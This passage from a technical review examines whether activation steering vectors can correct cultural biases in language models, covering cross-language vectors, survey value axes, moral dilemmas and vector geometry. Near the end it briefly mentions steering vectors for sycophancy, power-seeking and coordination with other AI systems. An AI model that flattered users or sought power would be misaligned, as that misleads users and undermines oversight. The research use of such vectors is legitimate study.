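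A culture's vector can also produce content from a different culture. In sample responses to English prompts, the vector for Turkey produced a Levantine dance and a Syrian dip, and the vector for Bangladesh produced a dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are single examples, but they resemble the confusion between Ghana and Nigeria.

### The same contrast in different languages

A universal vector would be most useful if it worked in every language. Veselovsky and colleagues found that vectors built from English pairs also increased local answers to questions in the other four languages. Said and Shock's measurements suggest vectors may not always transfer between languages this way. They translated 1,628 English sentences about African and Western cities, languages, foods and landmarks into 12 languages, and computed the difference between the African and Western averages in each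 language.

At layer 19 of Gemma 4 31B, the direction for Danish was 26 degrees from the one for English, while those for Swahili and Zulu were 75 and 84 degrees away. The directions for the nine African languages were more similar to each other (average cosine 0.75) than to those for the three controls, Danish, Finnish and Quechua (0.35). This held across language families, although Yoruba and Igbo, which belong to the same family, were usually closer to each other than to Hausa, another Nigerian language from a different family.

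If these directions reflect how the model represents the contrast, an English vector would have little effect on that contrast in Zulu at that layer. But a language model produced the translations, and no one independently checked them. The English sentences came from 37 templates, some of which fit their subjects poorly. One described couscous as "situated in a region with a distinctive physical environment". Poor translations or differences in how the languages split into tokens could also rotate the directions. Said and Shock steered only in English, so they did not test whether the angles affect steering.

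### Where the wrong culture comes in

Researchers have located cultural errors at different stages of a model's processing. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a separate decoder for each layer of a model to answer questions in words about that layer's activations. They asked the model a cultural question, such as one about school food in Ethiopia, and gave the decoders only the activations for the instruction that followed the question.

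In Llama-3.1-8B, the decoded descriptions usually mentioned the topic first, then the culture, then an answer. For a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, they mentioned Japanese snacks at layers 10 to 14 and Korean snacks from layer 18. On average, the correct culture first appeared at layer 12.8 for China, 13.2 for the United States and 21.9 for Algeria. Before the correct culture appeared, the descriptions often named a wider region or a neighbour, such as North Africa or Morocco for Algeria. Japan was the most common wrong culture for all ten countries in Llama, and Yu and colleagues found that the United States was the most common in Gemma-3-4B.

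The decoder is a language model, so some of these errors may be its own. If its training data rarely mentioned Algeria, it might describe a clear Algerian representation as North African. Yu and colleagues confirmed that decoding activations from science questions gave much poorer matches to the cultural explanations. This shows that the decoder uses the activations, but not that it decodes all cultures equally well.

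Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, conclude that models' activations distinguish cultural traditions and that the failure comes later, when the model loses this distinction in producing its answer. They chose 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions. Across 18 models, a linear probe identified the tradition for 79% of the names on average. The models picked the right name from ten options 67% of the time, but produced it unaided only 26% of the time.

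Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The probe was given sentences that already contained the name, and a classifier using only the letters in the names scored 60%. To answer the open-ended question, a model has to produce the name from the tradition and role. A model could recognise Perun as Slavic but fail to recall him when asked for a Slavic thunder god. The multiple-choice test also supplied the name, so the drop from 67% to 26% may largely reflect the difference between recognising a name and recalling it.

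Chelombitko and colleagues also replaced activations from a prompt about one tradition with those from a prompt about another. This switched the preferred name most often when made in the last quarter of the layers. Veselovsky and colleagues, by contrast, could transfer the local answer between prompts at about layers 23 to 30 of Gemma-2-9B's 42. The findings are compatible, because a model might select a culture in its middle layers and a particular name near the end.

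A single steering vector can counteract a consistent default, but it can't supply a different missing name for each question. In the multiple-choice test, 49% of the wrong answers about Roman mythology named the Greek figure with the same role, so a vector pointing away from Greek mythology might correct some of them. Errors in free answers were much more scattered. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time.

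The language of the question also affected recall. Recall of Greek mythology was 24 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, and recall of Chinese mythology was 7 points higher in Chinese. Accepting a correct answer in either language scored 8 points higher than using the better language alone. Some of the knowledge is therefore available only in certain contexts, which a fixed vector may not be able to reproduce.

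### Names, dishes and other surface cues

Most of these studies identify a culture by its names, foods and customs. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much such cues can mislead. They collected 89,253 texts about occupations from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, and extracted the cultural details. In automated ratings, these details were most relevant to the culture linked to the language of the text. But a classifier's ability to identify that language dropped substantially after the researchers translated the details into English, and again after they masked the names.

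Feng and colleagues analysed the finished texts with a separate embedding model, so their results don't describe the activations of the 12 models. But the same problem affects steering vectors. Khanuja and colleagues found that 14.11% of the features they selected for the smaller Gemma-2-2B came from the first layer when they used only the web statements, all of which named their country. Adding the statements written without country names cut this to 0.17%. A vector built from the web statements alone would partly have represented the word "Canada" or "Canadian".

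Removing country names doesn't remove every cue, nor should it, because knowing that gelato is Italian is cultural knowledge, even if a model needs only the word "gelato" to identify the country. But such words can mislead researchers who use them to judge whether steering has made a whole response more Italian. A vector could add gelato to a story about a family dinner but leave the family's manners, the time of the meal and the order of the courses American. Masking the names and dishes in steered responses before rating them would show how much else had changed.

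## Cultural values: steering along survey dimensions

Even a model with accurate facts about what people eat in Lagos or Seoul has to take a position when a user asks whether a daughter should obey her father. Researchers who study cultural values compare a model's positions with survey answers from different countries. Survey researchers have already reduced those answers to a few dimensions. Each dimension has two opposite ends, as a contrastive pair requires, so values are the easiest part of culture to test with one vector per dimension.

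### Two axes from ten questions

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their social, political and religious values since the 1980s. The Inglehart–Welzel map summarises their answers along two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, and the vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Each axis has five indicators.

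| Answers at the survival end | Answers at the traditional end |
|---|---|
| Security matters more than self-expression | God is very important |
| Not very happy | Children should learn obedience and faith, not independence |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Abortion is never justifiable |
| Would not sign a petition | Strong national pride |
| One must be careful about trusting people | More respect for authority would be good |

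According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), the map comes from a factor analysis of these indicators, which looks for a few underlying quantities that would explain why certain answers go together. The analysis gives each respondent two scores, and a country's position on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the two axes account for about 71% of the variance between societies and that the results of successive survey waves correlate above 0.9. The axes summarize the differences well, but other researchers have divided values differently. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) lists three rivals to Inglehart's framework: Schwartz's ten basic values, Hofstede's six dimensions and the GLOBE project's nine. An engineer could build two, six, nine or ten vectors from these frameworks,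 and the number would depend on the choice of questionnaire rather than on the model.

### Dilemmas in place of survey questions

Dang, Kieu and Masud steered models along the two axes in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They first needed a way to measure a model's position on them. When they asked models survey questions directly, 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale, and Llama refused up to 30% of the time, depending on the prompt.

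The researchers therefore turned the questions into dilemmas with two options. For example, the question about the importance of religion became a dilemma in which the model has to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Another language model wrote candidate dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600, spread evenly over family, workplace and legal settings. They used half to build vectors and half for testing.

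The model sees the options as A and B, and the researchers read the scores (logits) it gives to the two letters. If z₊ is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and z₋ the score for the other, then

P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

They averaged P over the scenarios, rescaled it to the range of the original survey answers, and calculated the model's position on the map.

The dilemmas do not always measure what the survey measures. Two human annotators and a language model judged 296 of the 300 test items acceptable by majority vote. But when 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, their two sets of answers were significantly related for only six of the ten indicators, and for one of those six, trust, the correlation was negative (−0.30). The happiness dilemmas ask people to choose between happiness and duty, not to say how happy they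 are.

Each steering vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the training dilemmas followed by the text of one option and on the same dilemmas followed by the text of the other. The texts contained no answer letters and named no country, so each vector represents the contrast between the two ends of an axis. The researchers added each vector at the four layers where it had the strongest and most consistent effect.

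### How far one vector moved the models

In all three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the movement reversed when α changed sign and levelled off at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6. Dang and colleagues say this plateau limits how far a single steering direction can shift a model.

The effect of steering could level off in the same way even if the concept were perfectly one-dimensional. P can't rise above 1 or fall below 0, and most models also rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. In the three-number model, h = (2, 1, 5) has a cosine of 0.37 with v = (3, 4, 0). Adding v ten times raises the cosine to 0.995, and adding it twenty times raises it to 0.999. After rescaling, the layer receives almost the same input in both cases, so the second ten additions have almost no effect.

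The researchers then tried to bring each model to the average position of people in Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Each cell of the table gives three distances from the human position, first for the unsteered model, then for the model with a prompt describing a person from that country, and last for the model with both that prompt and a steering vector.

| Model | Denmark | India | Mexico | Vietnam |
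|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.14 → 1.19 → 1.63 | 3.66 → 2.55 → 0.75 | 3.90 → 3.02 → 1.60 | 3.05 → 1.18 → 1.67 |
| Llama | 1.71 → 1.68 → 1.30 | 2.45 → 2.20 → 1.86 | 2.65 → 2.76 → 2.05 | 1.80 → 1.53 → 1.14 |
| Qwen | 2.08 → 2.03 → 0.48 | 3.59 → 2.40 → 0.63 | 3.81 → 3.48 → 0.59 | 2.97 → 2.87 → 0.30 |

Qwen came close to all four countries, while Llama barely moved. Gemma did worse with the vector added than with the prompt alone for Denmark and Vietnam. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 73.4% to 70.0% in Qwen, from 60.8% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 58.5% to 57.5% in Llama.

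These results are weaker evidence about what the models contain, because the vector itself carried no information about any country. The researchers supplied the target through the prompt, which listed the country's typical answers to the ten survey questions, and through α, which they chose by minimising the distance to that country on separate dilemmas.

### Movement along the wrong axis

Dang and colleagues measure the entanglement between the two axes with a ratio:

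E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

E is 0 if the model moves only along the chosen axis and 1 if it moves equally far along both axes. The table shows E for the vector alone and for the vector with a country prompt.

| Model | All scenarios | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Llama | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
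| Qwen | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.80 |

The prompt helped most in Llama, though Llama's ratio of 0.53 has a standard deviation of 0.19. The prompt did not help with workplace dilemmas in any model.

A ratio like this becomes unstable when the intended shift is small. At α = 0.2, the horizontal vector moved Qwen by +0.15 in workplace dilemmas and −0.22 in legal ones, which nearly cancelled, leaving an overall shift of −0.0013. An unintended shift of 0.01 would make E almost 8. The averages in the table are therefore sensitive to which strengths and scenarios they include.

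The researchers note that the two axes are also correlated across human populations (r = 0.474 by country) and suggest that the entanglement in the models mirrors this. A plausible reason for the human correlation is that, as people become more prosperous and better educated, their descendants tend to become both more secular and more self-expressive, according to the World Values Survey. This moves a society from the lower left of the map towards the upper right.

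But 0.77 and 0.474 can't be compared as degrees of entanglement, because E and r measure different things. The correlation r is a signed measure of how countries are scattered over the map, and stretching an axis doesn't change it. E is an unsigned measure of what one intervention did, and it depends on the units of the axes, so doubling the scale of the vertical axis doubles E for a horizontal vector.

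There is more than one way to convert the human correlation into a ratio comparable to E. If both axes have the same spread, a country one unit further to the right is on average 0.474 units higher, so 0.474 could serve as the human counterpart of E. Another way is to pick two countries at random and divide their vertical difference by their horizontal difference, ignoring signs. With equal spreads and a symmetrical scatter, the vertical difference is larger half of the time, so the median ratio is 1, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9. The models' ratios lie between 0.474 and 1 and would be compatible with almost any human correlation.

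E also has no sign, so a vector that moved a model one unit towards self-expression and 0.8 units towards tradition would have an E of 0.8, even though it went against the human pattern. The plots are better evidence of a resemblance than the ratio is, because they show the two vectors moving each model along similar paths. The paths can't be identical if the averages cover both axes equally. On a shared straight path, the two ratios would be reciprocals, such as 0.5 and 2, and the average of two reciprocals is never below 1.

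### Less cultural explanations

Some of the entanglement could come from the scoring. In a factor analysis, every question can contribute to both scores. Suppose the horizontal score is 0.8a + 0.3b and the vertical score is 0.3a + 0.8b, where a is a model's average on the five horizontal questions and b its average on the five vertical ones. If a vector raises a by 1 and leaves b alone, the model moves 0.8 across and 0.3 up, so E is 0.375 even though the vector changed only the answers it was supposed to change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which compares models with surveys over time, uses a simpler rule that assigns each question to one axis and weights the questions on that axis equally, for people and models alike. Under that rule, E would be zero in this example. Rescoring the existing answers this way would show how much of the entanglement remains.

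More seriously, the horizontal vector moved Llama in the wrong direction, unless a sign changed somewhere in the reporting. At α = 0.2, it should have pushed the models towards self-expression, but Llama shifted by −0.17 to −0.26 in all three settings, and negative values in this paper mean a shift towards survival.

A vector that made the model less decisive could do this. The unsteered models mostly chose the secular and self-expressive options. Suppose z₊ exceeds z₋ by 4 in the dilemmas for both axes, so P is 0.98. If steering halves every gap to 2, P falls to 0.88. The model moves towards the survival and traditional ends together, and probably gets closer to India and Vietnam, although the vector contains nothing about values. Reversing the vector would make the model more decisive and reverse the movement, as Dang and colleagues observed.

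They compared steering with prompts and with the unsteered model, but not with random vectors of the same length. One could also split the test dilemmas by the unsteered model's choice, which would take little work and no new vectors. A vector for self-expression should push both groups towards the self-expressive option, whereas a vector for indecision would push the groups in opposite directions, each towards an even split.

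### Six moral preferences for each country

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used a target with six dimensions rather than two survey axes. The target comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The data show how strongly people in each country favour humans over animals, the young over the old, and the many over the few, and how much gender, fitness and social status affect their choices. The researchers put 310 such dilemmas to a model for each of 20 countries and measured the distance between the model's six preferences and the country's.

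Their own method, DISCA, leaves the activations alone. It asks the model to answer as four personas built from World Values Survey data, three for different age groups and one for the whole country. For each persona it records the gap between the scores for the two answers, and it moves the model's own gap towards the average of the four. The idea behind the name is that a panel that disagrees is a poor guide. If the correct shift is Δ, the personas' errors have variance τ² and there are N personas, the best fraction of the average shift to apply is

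γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

With Δ = 1 and four personas, γ is 0.8 when τ² is 1 and 0.5 when τ² is 4. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so DISCA approximates this rule. It searches near the average for an adjustment that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps less of it when two runs of the search give different results. After the first 50 dilemmas, it also pulls each answer towards the running average for that country.

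The table gives the average distances for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Lower is better.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Fixed shift in the answer scores | 0.439 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Unsteered, all gaps divided by 8 | 0.381 |
| Prompts with six personas | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

Steering reduced the distance by 5% and DISCA by 24%, but this comparison doesn't show that a single vector is inadequate for a target with several dimensions. A vector of adjustable strength moves the model's six preferences roughly along a line. Moving along a random line through the starting point to the point nearest the target would remove a sixth of the squared distance on average, reducing the distance from 0.454 to about 0.414. Steering only reduced it to 0.430, probably because none of the methods could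 use the human data to choose when to stop. A better choice of layer or strength might therefore help, so 0.430 is weak evidence of the best a single vector could achieve.

The measure also favors less extreme answers. If people spare the larger group 70% of the time, a model that always spares it has an error of 0.3, while one that answers at random has an error of only 0.2. Dao-Sy and colleagues checked for this by dividing every gap by the same number, which makes the answers less extreme without adding cultural information. Dividing by 8 brought Phi-4 to 0.381, a much better score than steering achieved, although they needed the human data to find a good divisor.

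DISCA's gains depend only partly on which country's profile it uses. When the researchers gave it a random or very different country's profile, the distance rose by 0.001 to 0.003 in one model and by about 0.02 in a larger one. Most of the improvement came from averaging the personas and the running average. Removing the adjustment that depends on disagreement lowered the distance slightly in all seven models tested.

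### Left and right in four dimensions

Political opinions are the clearest case of values that people habitually place on one line, from left to right. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that this line mixes different concepts. Their example is France's National Front, which is commonly called far right but supports left-leaning economic policies. They used four axes instead: equality versus markets, a global versus a national outlook, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition.

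A simple calculation supports their worry. If a model stored the four contrasts along perpendicular directions, a left–right vector built from equal numbers of examples of each would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its cosine with each contrast would be 0.5, and its projection share in each would be a quarter. A party on the left in two dimensions and on the right in the other two would have a position of zero along this vector and look centrist. Using the vector to push a model to the left would change its views on taxes, borders, policing and religion together.

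Hu and colleagues wrote about 10,000 statements on 17 topics, trained vectors on eight open models and compared them. In Llama3-8B, the vectors for economic equality (left) and authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 in layer 28. They conclude that their method disentangles the concepts as the text passes through the model, but they used the same method at both layers, so the difference must come from the activations. They also found that left-leaning and right-leaning statements almost overlap in early layers, so the early vectors may mostly represent something other than politics, such as the phrasing the statements share.

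Their comparison of probes is better evidence. A probe trained on a single left–right axis did nearly as well as the separate probes on held-out statements like those in the training data. On questions from two published political tests, its accuracy dropped, while the separate probes stayed accurate. The single probe had evidently learned a mixture that suited the training data.

They also steered Mistral 7B on whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Steering left made the model question inheritance, steering right made the model praise it, and steering right too strongly made the text incoherent. But their main steering experiments concern economics, so they do not show whether a vector for equality leaves a model's views on authority unchanged.

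The same objection applies to the survey axes. "Self-expression" combines attitudes to homosexuality, petitions, strangers, security and happiness. These correlate across countries, but a model might store them separately. If it used five orthogonal directions, one vector for the axis would have a projection share of a fifth in each. In Dang's search for the best layers, steering had a particularly large effect on Gemma's answers about signing petitions, which hints at separate storage.

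### Letters and meanings

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where a vector can change the answer without changing any cultural value. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from NormBank, a collection of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. While they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

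A vector towards "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it represents the meaning, but should still favour C if it represents the letter. The table gives the average change in the model's preference under each interpretation, as a difference in log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Following the old letter | Following the meaning |
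|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In every new arrangement, the effect depended more on the old letter than on the meaning. In two of them, steering slightly reduced the model's preference for the right meaning. Someone who had tested only the original arrangement would have reported a strong vector for social norms.

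Gao and colleagues traced 96.3% of the effect to a component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length. This component lies in directions that raise one answer letter's score over another's. The rest of the vector had almost no effect on this measure. A component's share of the squared length can therefore differ greatly from its share of the influence on the answers.

On Social Chemistry 101, another collection of judgements about behaviour, however, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter in all five new arrangements. The pairs came from different situations, and the researchers used middle layers, so several things could explain the difference. Results also varied by model. On a test of logical inference, the effect followed the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen.

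### How far the objection reaches

Gao and colleagues cite Dang's paper among the studies that leave open what an intervention controls. Their narrower objection, that a steering vector may learn the answer letters, probably doesn't apply to Dang's vectors, which come from the text of the options without the letters. When Gao and colleagues also excluded the letters, by taking activations from the end of the scenario before the model had seen the answer options, the letter effect shrank by 98.3%.

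The layers differ as well. With vectors of equal length, the old letter gained an advantage over the meaning only in later layers and had none halfway through the models. Dang and colleagues steered at about 29% to 53% of the models' depth.

Dang and colleagues also assigned the letters at random in the test. This does not fully protect the result from a letter preference, because they averaged probabilities. Suppose the secular option leads by 2, so P is 0.88, and a vector adds 2 to the score for A. P rises to 0.98 when A is the secular option and falls to 0.50 when B is, for an average of 0.74. A pure preference for A would therefore pull the model towards the middle of the map along both axes. But a preference for B would pull it the same way, so reversing the vector would not reverse the movement. They did see a reversal, which is good evidence that letters were not the main cause.

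The broader objection still applies to these vectors. A vector built from option texts can pick up any feature the secular or self-expressive options share, such as a willingness to change existing rules or a particular way of writing, since the same language model wrote them all. Randomising the letters does not remove such features. If the options for both axes shared one, both vectors would contain it, and each would move a model along both axes. The result would look like entangled values, but it would not show whether an engineer could still combine two vectors to control each axis separately.

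Multiple-choice scores are a poor substitute for checking what a steered model writes in free text. Gao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on published vectors for three other behaviours in Llama 2. The refusal vector greatly raised the model's preference for the refusing option but did not make it refuse more often in its own replies. The vector for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, made the written replies more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score. Dang and colleagues measured values only through the choice between A and B. Qwen's steered answers put it 0.30 from the average Vietnamese respondent on the map, but nobody has yet tested whether its advice to a Vietnamese family would shift in the same way.

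## Can one vector capture a cultural bias? The argument step by step

The argument that one vector cannot correct a cultural bias has four premises:

1. Cultures differ in several ways that vary separately.
2. Language models encode these differences in more than one dimension.
3. A fixed vector shifts every activation along one line.
4. Correcting a cultural bias requires changing the differences separately.

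If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because movement along one line can't change two quantities independently. The premises about cultures and models hold up fairly well. The premise about lines needs a correction, and the premise about separate changes is true of only some cultural biases.

### Several differences and several dimensions

Survey data support the premise about cultures. Countries' positions on one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map account for only 22% of the variance in their positions on the other. People within a country differ too. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used 959 Americans' answers to a questionnaire on the 19 values in a recent version of Schwartz's theory. Each value was the top priority of at least eight respondents, so a single profile of "American values" would average over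 people who disagree.

There is good evidence that models use several dimensions to represent cultural knowledge. Khanuja and colleagues found separate features for the food of different countries, and also features that distinguish countries by their low activity. For example, two features for British identity were much less active than average in texts about East Asia.

The evidence on values is thinner. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. Halfway through Llama 2 7B Chat, the vectors pointed in similar directions for values that Schwartz groups together, but also for some that he treats as opposites, such as security and self-direction. The model's arrangement of values therefore only partly matches Schwartz's theory. The ten probes also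 don't prove that there are ten dimensions, since ten datasets would produce ten different vectors even if the model used only three or four dimensions.

### A line can become a curve

Adding a fixed vector at one layer shifts every activation there in the same direction. But later layers are non-linear, so the same shift can have different effects in different contexts.

Suppose an activation's position along the vector is x, and two neurons in a later layer control how much the model's advice favours obedience. One affects advice about parents and outputs max(0, x + p − 1), where p is 1 in texts about parents and 0 elsewhere. The other affects advice about employers and outputs max(0, x + q − 1), where q is 1 in texts about employers and 0 elsewhere. If x is 0, both neurons output 0 in either kind of text. Adding 1 to x makes each neuron output 1 in texts about its own subject, but it still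 outputs 0 in texts about only the other.

One vector can therefore change two kinds of advice, each in the context where it applies. But the engineer still controls only one number, the strength α. Because later layers are non-linear, the model's behaviour across all contexts can follow a curve instead of a straight line as α varies. The curve may bend through many dimensions, but it is still one-dimensional. In this example, the engineer couldn't use α to increase obedience to parents and leave obedience to employers unchanged.

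Using a fixed steering strength makes the effects harder to predict. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), a model expressed different value preferences when asked matching questions in different languages, so a vector tested in one language might act on different starting preferences in another. A fixed strength can still be useful. The researchers steered towards 12 Chinese social values at the same strength, and accuracy on an independent benchmark improved for five of the seven values it shared with those 12.

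### One target or many

The premise about separate changes is the weakest. Suppose a researcher measures four values on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's average answers are (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9), and the average answers of people in the target country are (0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4). The gap is a single vector, (−0.3, 0.4, 0, −0.5). If the answers depend linearly on the activations and can vary independently, one steering vector can close the whole gap, because the four values have to change by different amounts but always in the same proportions.

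A second country at (0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9) has a gap of (0.1, −0.1, −0.3, 0). This isn't a multiple of the first gap, so the second country needs its own vector. With many countries, an engineer could store one vector for each or combine four vectors in different amounts. Several dimensions are needed when the same set of vectors has to work for several countries.

Some biases have only one direction because they are defined by two options, such as a preference for American answers over local ones. The universal vector for local answers corrected part of that preference. An engineer who wants only one overall shift, such as less reliance on stereotypes about age, may not need separate control either.

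Dao-Sy and colleagues tried to steer Phi-4 toward each country's moral preferences with a single vector. To find the vector, they contrasted prompts to answer as a person from that country with a certain value and prompts to answer as someone with the opposite values. Adding it at layer 32 produced only a small improvement. They consider this consistent with a mismatch between one fixed direction and a target with six preferences. But having six preferences doesn't by itself create a mismatch, because the gap between the model's averages and a country's is also a single vector. A simpler explanation is that the prompts described survey values while the test measured preferences about whom a car should spare, so the vector may have pointed in a different direction from the gap. Dao-Sy and colleagues accept that a more thorough search for a direction might do better.

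One vector per country still fails if the gap changes with context. Suppose a model is too individualist about family life and too collectivist about work by the same amount. The average gap is zero, and any fixed shift that improves advice about families makes advice about work worse. This would happen even if individualism were perfectly one-dimensional.

A fixed vector can therefore fail for at least three reasons, each with its own remedy:

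| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Two countries need changes in different proportions | More vectors |
| Interference | A vector for secular values also changes self-expression | A correction for the overlap |
| Context | Family questions need a push one way, work questions the other | A push that depends on the input |

### Separating two overlapping directions

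In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steering along one survey axis also moved the models along the other. If this second shift is interference between two linear concepts, an engineer can correct it exactly.

Let u₁ and u₂ be directions of length one with cosine c, and suppose that later layers read two values as the dot products h·u₁ and h·u₂. Adding u₁ raises the first reading by 1 and the second by c. To leave the second reading alone, subtract the part of u₁ that lies along u₂, which gives u₁ − cu₂. Its dot product with u₂ is c − c = 0, and its dot product with u₁ is 1 − c². Dividing by 1 − c² restores the full effect on the first reading:

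w = (u₁ − cu₂) / (1 − c²)

For example, if u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then c = 0.6 and w = (1, −0.75). Adding w changes the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

This requires a larger push. The squared length of u₁ − cu₂ is 1 − c², so w has length 1/√(1 − c²). A longer w also magnifies errors in the engineer's estimate of u₂. If that estimate is off by a vector of length 0.05, the second reading can change by up to 0.05 times the length of w.

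| Cosine c | Length of w | Largest unwanted change from an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.87 | 2.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.35 |

At a cosine c of 0.75, controlling the two readings separately requires a vector w about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary push, which may be acceptable. As c approaches 1, the length of w grows without limit, and the push will eventually move activations outside the range that later layers can handle. At c = 1 the two readings are always equal, so no vector can change one without the other.

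The formula assumes that both readings are linear at the layer where the engineer adds w, and that u₁ and u₂ are the directions later layers use to read the values. Steering vectors may not be those directions. For the representation vectors of cats and happiness, (1, 0) and (1, 1), scaled to length one, the formula gives the cat probe vector, (1, −1). Adding that vector lowers happiness, whereas adding (1, 0) leaves it unchanged, so the correction causes the interference it was meant to remove. The angle between two steering vectors is therefore not enough to tell whether they interfere, and an engineer has to steer with one and measure the effect on the other value.

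### More concepts than dimensions

Separation can also be impossible when no two directions coincide. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so three concepts have to overlap.

The triangle of regions shows why the formula can't be extended to this case. The directions from its centre to the corners are (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. A vector that changed only the reading for A would have to be perpendicular to the directions for both B and C, but in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. The three readings always add up to zero, so changing one always changes at least one other.

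Superposition creates the same problem in real layers, so an engineer can't expect to isolate one concept from all the others. Controlling a short list of values is much easier. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 19 estimated value directions will almost certainly be linearly independent, and the same algebra gives a vector that changes one reading and leaves the other 18 unchanged. That vector may still change a concept that isn't on the list.

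Under the hypothesis, overlap also explains why a steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others, even though every concept is still linear. For each prompt, the straight path from the current activation to one that expresses the desired concept is the axis of an imaginary cylinder. A steering vector pushes the activation partly along this axis and partly sideways. The sideways push can help or hinder, depending on how much of it comes from the desired concept and how much from other concepts.

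The axis alone doesn't reveal that mixture. In the triangle, a difference of (1, 0) could mean more of A or less of both B and C, because subtracting the directions of B and C also gives (1, 0). The same vector might therefore have different effects on two prompts with the same axis.

The test covered 100 concepts, using Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B. It compared pairs of prompts to see whether those with similar axes needed similar steering strengths before the concept appeared. It found no meaningful relationship (a correlation of −0.034). This agrees with the hypothesis, but noisy measurements of the required strength could also have hidden a relationship.

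In another experiment, the researchers shrank the sideways part of each steering vector. As they had predicted, the concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. But shrinking part of a vector shortens the whole vector, which would probably have both effects anyway. Comparing vectors of equal length would be a better test. The geometry is a plausible explanation for failures that depend on context, but there is less direct evidence for the cylinder itself.

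### Setting several traits at once

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) addresses interference by setting traits to chosen levels instead of pushing each activation by a fixed amount. The experiments mainly used Llama 2 7B Chat and traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. The vectors for power and coordination had a cosine similarity of 0.87.

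Setting a second trait can undo the change to the first. Suppose the directions are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2.2, 1.6). Setting its position along the first direction to zero gives (0, 1.6). Then setting its position along the second to zero gives (−0.77, 0.58), which moves its position along the first from zero to −0.77.

Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by writing the activation as a sum of amounts of the two directions, here 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8). They replace both amounts and add the parts back together, so the order makes no difference. Anything outside the plane of the two directions stays the same. Raising the first amount by 1 would add (1, 0), as ordinary steering does, but they measure the current amounts and set them to new levels.

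To measure interference, the researchers held one trait's steering strength fixed, varied the other's, and recorded how much the first trait's score moved. Lower numbers in the table mean less interference. The middle column averages the results for trait pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87. The last column shows how much the wealth-seeking score moved as they varied the steering strength of short-sightedness. That pair has a cosine of only 0.03.

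| Method | Similar directions | Nearly perpendicular pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Setting positions, measured trait last | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Setting both amounts together | 0.83 | 0.22 |

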